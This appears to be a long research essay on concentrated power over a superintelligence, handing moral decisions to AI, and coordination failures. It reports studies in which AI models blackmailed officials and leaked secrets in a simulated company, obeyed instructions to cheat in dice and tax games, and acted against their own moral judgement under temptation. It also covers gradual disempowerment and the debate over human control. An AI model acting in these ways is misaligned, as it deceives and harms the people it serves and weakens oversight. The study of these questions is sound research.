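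Seth Herd, who writes about how to keep advanced AI under control, is more optimistic than Habryka about what power does to people. He accepts that power and bad conduct have gone together throughout history, but he thinks that the struggle to get power and keep it is what corrupts. In a 2026 debate he argued that completely secure power would tend to make rulers *better*:

1. How people behave, and in the long run what they are like, depends heavily on their circumstances.
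2. Fear and rivalry make people worse, and safety makes them better.
3. Every ruler so far has been in danger. A monarch who lost the throne might be tortured to death along with his family, and none could escape old age.
4. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, and could find out the truth about anything by asking.
5. Over decades or centuries, a ruler who started out with slightly more goodwill than malice would therefore become kinder.

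Herd supports this with cases in which rulers did harm for practical reasons or by mistake. Russian nobles could not free their serfs without impoverishing themselves, and some of the worst treatment seems to have come from nobles facing financial ruin. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals to do it that output collapsed in the following years. A ruler with a superintelligence would be neither poor nor badly informed.

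He gives a 90–99% chance of a good or very good result if one person gains secure control of a superintelligence, and a 1–10% chance of a very bad one. The bad cases come mostly from people with more sadism than empathy. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, he guesses that about 1% of people are like this, but up to 10% of those who might end up in charge, because such people seek power. He has also said the good result doesn't depend on anyone's character improving, because a ruler who wished people slightly more good than harm could tell the AI to make their lives better.

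Herd would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence yet. He defends concentrated power mainly because he is more afraid of a world where many people have AI systems that can design new weapons and each person has a reason to strike first.

His opponent in the debate, who writes as cousin_it, thinks people have usually suffered more when their rulers had more power over them and answered to them less. King Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. Herd attributes the atrocities in the Congo to the profits from rubber. The example doesn't show which explanation is right, since Leopold had both more power over the Congolese and more to gain from abusing them.

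cousin_it argues that rulers who don't need their subjects are no safer for them. The early United States had little use for Native Americans' labour and drove them off their land. Herd says this too was greed, which a ruler who already had everything wouldn't feel. But that is true only if the ruler's wants are limited. A ruler who wanted every galaxy for his own project would have the same motive as the settlers. Even a ruler with plenty to spare might prefer to give the surplus to new creatures designed to please him rather than to his subjects.

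They also disagree about the advice rulers would get from AI. cousin_it expects rulers to insist on an AI that never questions them, and to grow more self-important as a result. Herd thinks that a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if asked, and that a ruler would remember asking, whereas people who deceive themselves in the ordinary way don't notice it. He also expects people who seize power to see asking for flattery as weak. But a ruler could avoid being questioned without asking to be lied to, by telling the AI to keep to practical matters and thinking of that as efficient.

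A commenter on the debate disputes the claim that safety improves people, arguing that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings, which people seldom seek out when they are comfortable. The commenter imagines giving a three-year-old everything he asks for, with no difficulties and no growing up unless he asks for those too. He probably wouldn't become a good man, and an adult who got every wish might not do much better. Herd replies that the ruler wouldn't need to strive for anything, because ordinary goodwill would be enough. But a well-meaning ruler who made no effort wouldn't correct his mistakes. If he had never wondered whether digital minds can suffer, he would have no reason to order the AI to help them.

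### Experiments on power

In most psychological experiments on power, people only imagine having it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students real power over other people's money. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about payments to followers in the same room.

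By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 while the follower lost 180. Some had three followers, who split the same total losses between them. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra points.

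| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

More powerful leaders were clearly more selfish, but they also faced different temptations. The fourth option let them take three times as much. With three followers, each lost only 20 points when the leader took 50, and some leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. Real rulers can likewise become very rich by taking a little from each subject.

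In the second experiment, students agreed almost unanimously about what was right, but minutes later some of them did something else. Before anyone became a leader, the students said what a responsible leader should do. Only 3.3% chose the option that enriched the leader at the followers' expense, and Bendahan and colleagues told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. Partway through, 72 of them gained two more followers, and later a still more selfish option. Selfish choices were most common among leaders who had both more power and high testosterone. Leaders who had scored well on a test of honesty took less at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

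Power may affect moral thinking as well as conduct. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied leaders' power in the same two ways and found that those with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way. They also found suggestive evidence that this less principled reasoning made leaders more selfish. If so, someone who sincerely shared a moral consensus might find reasons to abandon it after gaining power.

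Other research suggests that the effect depends on who has the power. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. When people felt powerful, they acted less selfishly if being moral was a strong part of their identity and more selfishly if it was a weak part. Power seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation, and the others less alert. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review article, suggests that this happens because power frees people to express what they are already like.

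This seems to conflict with the Swiss finding that honesty did not protect leaders from the effects of power, but the studies measured different things. An honest person may refuse to lie and still see nothing wrong with openly taking a larger share. DeCelles and colleagues also studied people's sense of power, whereas the Swiss leaders controlled the money. If character does determine how power affects people, the average effect is a poor guide to how a sole ruler would behave, and much depends on who that ruler is.

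A lack of power can also make people behave badly. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links lower power to more lying by people who want to make themselves look good. That fits Herd's view that insecurity is to blame, but the Swiss leaders fit it less well. Their followers didn't know who they were and couldn't retaliate, so the leaders had nothing to fear, and many of them still took the money. But they were students who could use the money, whereas Herd's ruler would be both safe and unimaginably rich. No laboratory can put anyone in that position, let alone for a century.

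The historical evidence has the same gap. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, Herd says he looked at hereditary rulers who had lived under fairly little pressure and thought about half had ruled well. The others, he says, favoured the nobles around them and neglected everybody else. Another reader warns that people have always liked to blame a king's advisers for his faults. One of Habryka's critics points out that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal once nobody could check them. Herd could answer that even they had to fear assassins. But that answer would apply to every dictator who has ever lived, so the historical record could neither support nor refute his theory.

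### How much a small risk matters

Suppose that a good future has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and a very bad future is N times as bad as the good one is good. If the chance of the very bad future is p, and the future is otherwise good, handing power to the ruler is better than extinction only if

(1 − p) − pN > 0

which means that N must be less than (1 − p)/p.

| Estimate | p | Worse than extinction if N is above |
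|---|---|---|
| Habryka, that Putin has a lasting taste for cruelty | 3% | 32 |
| Herd, that a sole ruler would bring about a very bad future | 1–10% | 99 to 9 |
| *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, that a person would hurt others even when secure | 5–50% | 19 to 1 |

The three estimates are of different things, and a person who would hurt others wouldn't necessarily make the whole future very bad. But the table helps explain why people who agree about psychology can still disagree about what to do. Some of Habryka's critics think that preventing extreme suffering matters far more than creating happiness. For someone who puts N at 1,000, even a 1% risk is ten times too high. Habryka thinks this is a confused way to weigh suffering, and asks one critic whether he would choose a wonderful life that included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Choosing that life would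 show at most that a person may make the trade for herself, not that a ruler may make it by torturing someone else.

The calculation also counts every future that isn't very bad as equally good. Herd calls a future good if the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would broadly approve of it. He accepts that a ruler who kept a large share of the universe for pet projects might cause a moral tragedy compared with the best outcome. If only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, most of the rulers he regards as safe could fail to bring one about.

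Carlsmith argues that good intentions may not be enough. People's values look alike because they mostly apply them to familiar situations, where people of nearly every moral view condemn theft and approve of charity. But people with similar views could want opposite things if they had the power to rearrange galaxies. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while one who cares only about preventing suffering might prefer it empty. Carlsmith thinks many people would still do far better than an AI with arbitrary goals. But he says nobody has properly defended the convenient hypothesis that most people would reach similar values on reflection.

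### Whether a ruler would ask, and obey the answer

Even if Putin's CEV is good, it has no effect unless he finds out what it is and acts on it. An obedient AI carries out the instructions its owner gives, not the ones he would give after a million years of thought. A commenter says that giving Putin absolute power would probably lead to something "much dumber" than his CEV, and Habryka largely agrees. He says he was imagining a ruler who avoids stupid mistakes because he has good AI help, and that most of the ways Putin might really come to power would go worse.

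Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thinks that a ruler very likely wouldn't reflect at all, because people dislike changing their minds and might ignore an AI that told them something strange or implied that they were bad. Habryka finds this hard to believe of someone like Putin, who understands the value of intelligence and would have thousands of years to increase his own. But greater intelligence might just make Putin a better strategist, since someone can become much better at getting what he wants without ever asking whether he should want it.

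A long life makes a ruler likely to reflect seriously on his values only if he is unlikely to close off that option first. Suppose, using invented figures, that he has a 1% chance each year of deciding to reflect. The chance that he does so at some point in 500 years is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. But suppose he also has a 3% chance each year of doing something that permanently rules out reflection, such as fixing his present values in place or altering his mind so that moral questions bore him. The chance that reflection comes first is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, however long he lives.

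Herd thinks few people would fix their values permanently, because it would mean giving up freedom, and a superintelligent adviser would warn them against it. Religious people might do it anyway, to make sure they never lost their faith. A more moderate safeguard would be to keep a copy of one's present self, which would have to approve any major change. That might stop a decent person from gradually turning into a monster, but it would also let a bigot's copy block changes that would make him less prejudiced.

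The order in which a ruler gains knowledge and self-control could also matter. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* imagines Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If the knowledge came first, he might realise that the Jews had not caused what he blamed them for, and drop his antisemitism in embarrassment. But if the self-control came first, he might make his convictions unchangeable before he learned anything, for fear that learning would weaken them. One reader objects that this misunderstands CEV, which is supposed to take account of all the paths that a person's reflection could follow. That may solve the problem for CEV as a definition, but a real ruler would follow only one path, and might choose it before he knew enough to choose well.

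Last, someone with this power would have to act on the answer. Suppose Ruth asks her superintelligence what she would want after a million years of reflection, and it predicts that she would want to give up control of it. She may believe the prediction and still not want to comply, or she may intend to comply but put it off. The same could have happened when she owned only a company, but now no court, rival or relative can hold her to a promise. She could order the AI in advance to carry out whatever her reflection recommended, even if she later objected. But she would give that order only if she already wanted what is good, whatever it turned out to be, more than she wanted to stay in charge.

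## Leaving moral action to AI systems

If Ruth doubts that she will act on her moral conclusions, she could have an AI act on them for her. An AI built to do what is right would have no children to favour and wouldn't put off signing. If enough powerful people delegated their decisions to such systems, moral agreement might lead to good outcomes even if people's own motivation to act morally stayed weak.

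### The case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He wants these AIs to keep doing moral philosophy and to change their aims whenever their conclusions change. They would then want the good *de dicto*, meaning they would want what is good, whatever that turns out to be.

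He expects such AIs to be more virtuous than people, because developers can build them with moral aims, whereas humans evolved through a process that had none. He also expects them to be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with a world that AI is changing quickly. He guesses that a future nobody steers by moral values would have less than a tenth of the value of one that follows a compromise between reasonable moral views, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of a future guided by the correct view. These guesses depend on the claim that only a narrow range of possible futures would be mostly great.

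People could instead stay in charge and take advice from the same AIs, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks they would ignore the advice that mattered most. People have already made the moral changes they minded least, so the errors that remain are the ones they least want to correct. He expects most people wouldn't care if an AI told them to take wild animals' suffering seriously. He compares a human veto over a superintelligence to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But unlike the beginner, who would soon lose the game and could see that he was wrong, a person who wrongly rejected an AI's moral advice would get no comparable sign of the mistake.

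Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions that AIs should meet before they take over most critical decisions:

- **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from how they behave when they could misbehave or from research into their internal workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** They want to find the moral truth and change their minds in response to evidence. Professional philosophers could judge whether they are better at philosophy than the best humans.
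- **No lock-in.** They don't try to make their present values permanent.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he thinks isn't yet true of current models.
- **Intelligence.** They are capable enough for the decisions they make, and vastly more capable than people before they make most of them.
- **Testing.** They have first done well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company, and then spent a period advising people on larger decisions.

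People could hand power to AI systems without a single dramatic transfer. Governments could give political rights to digital minds, which might soon outnumber human voters. In an interview with Forethought, Adelstein also discussed electing AI representatives, including a "President Claude".

### Agreeing to hand over, and sticking to it

People would still need enough motivation to leave moral action to AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they might have it, because they already accept that later generations with different values will take over the world. But people need no moral motivation to leave the world to their grandchildren, since they will die anyway. He also mentions chief executives who step aside for more capable successors. They usually do so because the successor will pursue the same goal more effectively, whereas a morally reflective AI might abandon Ruth's goals altogether.

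A third possibility is that people with opposed moral views might agree to let AIs decide, because each expects the AIs to prove them right. At most one of them can be entirely right, so the others will have a reason to regret the deal when the AIs announce their conclusions.

The essay's own account of human motives makes the problem worse. Bentham's Bulldog says few people believe in moral facts without caring about the good *de dicto*. But he also says people have little abstract moral motivation, which is why he expects them to ignore good advice. Both claims can be true if most people care about the good *de dicto* a little. In that case, handing moral action over to AI systems has to require so little sacrifice that a weak motive is enough.

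Leaving moral action to AI systems might require little sacrifice at first. One proposal is that humans could keep the solar system and a large share of resources while AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies, so they would give up little that they want. But someone who barely cares about a galaxy would have just as little reason to refuse if a nationalist offered to buy it.

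People would also have to leave the AIs in charge. Bentham's Bulldog wants any early handover to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, in case the AIs turn out to be flawed. But people could also use that process to take back control because the AIs were doing the right thing against their interests. Suppose Ruth puts an AI in charge of her company, and in the AI's third year it stops deleting workers and profits halve. She could say the AI had malfunctioned, and might believe it, because a wise AI and a defective one could both reach conclusions that shock her.

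Even a small risk of reversal adds up. If people had a hypothetical 1% chance each year of taking back control, the arrangement would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. Making it irreversible would turn it into a commitment device, like the young Russian's document, but nobody could then correct an AI with bad values. As a compromise, Ruth could let trustees remove the AI for deceiving them but not for costing her money. She could also delay any reversal by a year, so that a passing temptation wouldn't be enough.

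### How delegating affects honesty

People can also delegate a decision in order to avoid responsibility for it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point. They could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it. One group gave the program an explicit rule for which number to report for each possible roll. Another picked one of three sets of examples for it to learn from, which showed honest reporting, some cheating or constant cheating. The last group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their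 results were much the same.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| By choosing examples | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% |

The last figure probably exaggerates the change, because Köbis and colleagues counted every setting except full accuracy as cheating. Some people may have turned the dial part of the way without thinking of it as lying. But a vague goal makes cheating easier in just this way, by letting a person profit from a lie she never has to put into words. Ruth might never order an AI to delete workers who want to live, but she might still tell it to maximise profit and not ask how it does so.

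In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account, with no clear difference between those meant for humans and those meant for machines. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the time, while many of the humans refused even though it cost them money.

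Köbis and colleagues repeated this with a tax game, in which people who under-reported their earnings kept money that would have gone to the Red Cross. In the two games, humans followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models followed about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the dice game. Reminding the models that dishonesty is unfair had little effect on most of them in the dice game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions worked best, but developers would need to write a separate ban for each task.

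These models are old by the standards of late 2026, newer ones may refuse more often, and nobody could earn more than 60 cents from the dice. The results still suggest that owners could lose a restraint they have always had, which is that human subordinates sometimes refuse. Bentham's Bulldog's reflective AIs would restore it, but only if people chose to use them. When Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its past reports, the participants preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

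Delegation sometimes makes people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, though contributing is partly self-interested because everyone gains if the group succeeds. The same paper mentions an experiment in which people could choose someone to divide money on their behalf, and tended to choose whoever would give the least away. An owner choosing an AI to run her company might do the same.

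### Whether AI models act on their own moral judgements

Even if people chose AIs for their moral judgement, the AIs might not act on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated company in which AI models could read sensitive information and send e-mails on their own. For every developer tested, some models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors, although the same models did well on ordinary tests of moral judgement. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found a milder mismatch among 13 models, some of which gave high-minded justifications for choices that reflected less advanced moral reasoning. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play games in which the moral choice brought a smaller reward. Some models made that choice much more consistently than others.

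These studies mostly measure a model's actions against a general standard. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead compares each model's actions with its own judgement of the same case. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. The hospital will get a bonus if she reports less than 30, and the bonus would pay for three jobs, including hers. Asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently said she should report the true figure. When told it *was* Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

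Reblitz-Richardson also tested a version of each scenario without the temptation, to check whether the model was just inconsistent. In 19% of the scenarios that seemed to tempt it, OLMo-3 usually took an option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when the temptation was absent. It did so in 58% of cases when its operator ordered it to. The gap between 19% and 10% was close to what chance could produce, but a finer measure, based on the probability the model gave each option, showed a clearer effect.

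In a larger set of 586 scenarios, not selected for how tempting any model found them, temptation widened the gap between acting and judging by only 1.8 percentage points for OLMo-3 and 2.8 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reblitz-Richardson detected no effect in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, which had to answer without its usual reasoning. All five are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how those would behave.

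In an earlier experiment by Strakhov and Claude (2025), which Reblitz-Richardson discusses, nine models reversed a much larger share of their choices, 47.6%, when they moved from judging a dilemma to acting in it. But that figure counts changes in either direction, and each model answered only once in each role, so some of the reversals were probably random.

The comparison between Llama and Tulu 3 is more useful. Meta made Llama and the research institute Ai2 made Tulu 3 by further training the same pretrained model in different ways, and only Llama showed the gap. Externalists make a similar claim about people, that something besides moral judgement itself has to connect it with action. Developers can influence that connection in AI models through training, which they can't do with Ruth.

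### Whether models have motives

These experiments may not measure motivation. In the test that produced the 19% figure, OLMo-3 could reason before judging but had to act immediately by giving a single letter. Even without any temptation, it leaned further towards the wrong option when acting than when judging. We wouldn't conclude that a person lacked the will to do right because she blurted out an answer and corrected it after some thought. In the larger comparison of five models, the models both judged and acted immediately, so haste alone can't explain the gaps between judgement and action there. But OLMo-3 and Llama both acted more in line with their judgements when they first reasoned about what was at stake.

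Researchers often use words such as "preference" and "value" in a sense that does not require an AI to feel anything. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and tests 20 models by making them carry out the tasks they choose. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise uses "belief", "value" and "preference" only to describe behaviour and internal states that researchers can measure. This sense is enough for judging whether handing moral action over to AI would work, because an AI that reliably protected Ruth's workers would do them just as much good if it felt nothing.

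However, Bentham's Bulldog's argument depends on AIs changing what they do when they change their minds about what is good. A model can act on its present judgements without being disposed to do this. To test for the disposition, researchers would have to persuade a model of a new moral conclusion and then see whether its choices followed.

Discouragingly, Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning about the stakes moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following a written rule even in scenarios where following it would harm someone who wasn't present. Such a model would be a dependable employee, but it might keep obeying a law that let owners delete digital workers.

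### The dispute over human control

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand over decisions to AI at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. On this view, when AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it is irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well.

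Other executives rejected the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future".

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it were more efficient. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software by itself. A second Axios article, *Anthropic CEO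 pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his reply hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

Five days later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. None of these executives publicly defends letting AI govern. Anthropic also trains its Claude models to put safety ahead of their own ethical views. The company says it does this because its attempts to give Claude good values might fail (quoted in *Constitutional adapters*, 2026). Bentham's Bulldog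 could accept this priority for now, since alignment is the first of his conditions.

Amodei's objection would remain even if AIs met all six conditions, because it is about who has the right to decide. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and that the quality of the decisions may be what matters. But voters can remove their representatives, so the comparison holds only while people can take power back from AIs.

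His other reply, which is harder to answer, is that if digital minds have interests and vastly outnumber humans, keeping power in human hands would deny a voice to nearly everyone the decisions affect. A human electorate could follow every democratic procedure and still let Ruth delete her workers. But if the workers could vote, an owner able to copy them might make millions of copies of those who voted as he wished.

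It may also be hard to let AI systems complete tasks without letting them govern. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human work and thinking, it can weaken the means by which people influence society, such as voting and consumer choice, without anyone deciding to hand over power. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told an audience at Harvard that much of the industry already expects machines to take control, and that people share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). If control passes to AI in this way, people may never check whether the systems meet any of Bentham's Bulldog's conditions.

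Some philosophers want people to keep making certain decisions even when an AI would decide equally well. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that judges or doctors who leave grave decisions to AI degrade their own dignity and that of the people they owe a decision to. By that standard, Ruth may owe it to her workers to decide for herself whether to delete them. But a worker facing deletion would probably care more about surviving than about who made the choice.

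AI could also strengthen people's motives and leave the acting to them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that artificial moral advisers should inspire people to act morally instead of just telling them what to do. Ruth's adviser might introduce her to a worker due for deletion, which could move her more than another argument would. She could still end the conversation or replace the adviser with one that flattered her.

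## How many people must be motivated, and what else is needed

Suppose everyone comes to hold the same moral view and strongly wants to act on it, so nobody needs an AI system to act well for them. Ruth gives away her fortune, and her rival stops deleting his workers. The future could still go badly, and the view they share could be part of the reason.

### Shared beliefs that give people different aims

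Most people think that parents should put their own children before other people's. Two parents who share this belief agree about morality, but each has a different child to put first. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case in which both children would do better if neither parent acted on this belief.

Suppose Maria and Tom can't communicate, and each can give either 1 unit of benefit to their own child or 2 units to the other's child.

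| | Tom helps his own child | Tom helps Maria's child |
|---|---|---|
| Maria helps her own child | Each child gets 1 | Maria's child gets 3, Tom's gets 0 |
| Maria helps Tom's child | Maria's child gets 0, Tom's gets 3 | Each child gets 2 |

Whatever Tom does, Maria's child gets 1 more if she helps that child herself, and Tom is in the same position. Both help their own child, as they believe is right, and each child gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if each parent helped the other's child. Neither parent is selfish or weak-willed. In Parfit's most extreme version, each parent has four children in mortal danger and can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save one of their own, two children survive instead of six. Parfit accepts that loving parents might find it impossible to do anything else, and thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children.

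Maria and Tom could solve their problem with a phone call, as long as they kept their promises, but large groups find it harder. Parfit imagines poor fishermen who are exhausting the stocks that feed their families. Each man's children eat slightly better if he doesn't limit his catch, but if nobody limits his catch, all the children eat much worse. He thinks governments are often in the same position, because citizens everywhere can end up worse off when every government puts its own citizens first. Governments that agreed that each should put its own citizens first might race to claim star systems, and spend so much that all their citizens got less than a treaty would have given them.

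Parfit's solution is to change the shared belief. He argues that in such cases people should stop favouring their own, provided that enough others do the same. Suppose ten parents have $1,000 each, and every $1,000 paid into a common fund produces $3,000 of benefits, shared equally among the ten children. If nobody pays, each child gets $1,000. If four parents pay, each child gets $1,200 from the fund, so even the payers' children do better than if nobody had paid. Parfit would say that each parent ought to pay if she expects at least four to pay. Love for her own child won't make her pay, because her child would gain another $700 if she kept the money, so she has to believe that keeping it would be wrong.

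Parfit doesn't think the ordinary belief can be defended by saying that doing right matters more than getting good results, because morality isn't "a set of pointless rules". If parents ought to protect their children, it must matter whether the children are protected. He doesn't think that similar cases refute the theory that each person should do what is best for himself, since it isn't part of that theory that everyone would do well by following it. In Adams's (1989) summary of the argument, only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms".

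WAM-convergence would avoid this problem, because people who want the future as a whole to be as good as possible share an aim. But most people already believe in favouring their own, so if people came to agree about ethics, they might well agree that favouring their own is right.

### Competition, mistakes and early decisions

People who share an aim can still fail to steer events towards it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming spread this way. Early farmers were less well fed and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or started farming. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although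 most people probably wouldn't have chosen this if they could have decided together.

Digital minds could change much faster, because they might be able to copy and modify themselves easily. Those that worked hardest and cared least about anything else would win the most business and make the most copies of themselves. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds eventually lose the ability to have conscious experiences, because that ability doesn't help them compete.

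Moral agreement would reduce this danger, since people with the same aims have less to fight over. But a few exceptions could bring it back. Suppose agents who care only about expanding own a millionth of all resources, and their holdings grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's. If nobody stopped them, they would own half of everything in about 1,400 years. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete with such "locust-like" values. One commenter guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, and thought people would need serious safeguards if attackers in space had the advantage over defenders.

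Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of three things: a world government, very strong agreements between states, or defences so good that communities can ignore their rivals. If each has a 50% chance of being absent, given that the ones before it are absent, the chance that all three are absent is 12.5%. Dismissing the danger therefore requires being very confident that at least one of them will exist. AI could make that more likely, since systems that don't age and whose goals don't change could enforce an agreement indefinitely.

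People with the right values can also fail because they are wrong about the facts. Suppose everyone wants to fill distant galaxies with happy digital people and believes that a certain kind of computer can support consciousness. If that belief is wrong, they will build an enormous civilisation whose inhabitants experience nothing. Superintelligent advisers should make most factual mistakes rarer, but this one could be hard to detect because a machine might talk convincingly about feelings it doesn't have. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about ideas that spread easily because anyone who considers one is likely to adopt it. If such an idea also discouraged people from reconsidering it, a society might never give it up.

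Finally, people may come to share a moral view only after they have spread too far through space to act on it together. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gives an example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is about 110 million light-years across. If its inhabitants held a congress at the centre, delegates from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and news of their decisions would take another 55 million to get back. Even then, nobody could easily check whether distant settlers were keeping their promises. Tomasik concludes that people should divide up the reachable universe before the first ships leave.

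### What a motivated minority can buy

It would be a lot to hope that everyone will be morally motivated, so it matters what a minority could do. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a world in which at least one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today, holds the correct moral view and wants to spend most of their resources on it. They weight people by power, so a few very powerful people could be enough. If only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, they think this is the most likely way to reach one, provided the minority can trade with everyone else.

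In moral trade, people make a deal because at least one of them thinks it will make the world better. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. People can also buy moral improvements from people who don't care about those improvements. Suppose it would cost Ruth's rival $10 a year to protect each of his digital workers, and he sees no reason to do it. If campaigners would pay up to $500 per worker, any price between $10 and $500 leaves both sides better off, and the rival doesn't have to change his mind about ethics.

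Trade works best between groups that want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took every other galaxy within reach, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also gain if some want resources sooner and others can wait, or if some will accept risks that others won't. Sometimes they can share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might together create beings who are both blissful and wise.

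Compromise can be better for both sides than fighting, even when they start as enemies. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning. If winning is worth 100 to a side and losing is worth 0, fighting is worth 50 to each on average. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites, so the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and replace some others with lifelike robots. Tomasik guesses that each side might value this result at about 60.

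Trade achieves much less when both groups want as much as possible of the same thing. Two religious groups might each want every galaxy devoted to the worship of their own god. They have a lot in common, but neither can offer the other anything better than the galaxies it already owns. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to be usual among groups whose wants grow in proportion to their resources. Even if two equal such groups found a use for their galaxies that was almost ideal for both, each would only double what it had without the deal. Some groups might not want a compromise at all. Someone who thinks that doubling the size of a happy brain makes it four times as valuable will prefer a coin toss for all the matter in the universe to a guarantee of half.

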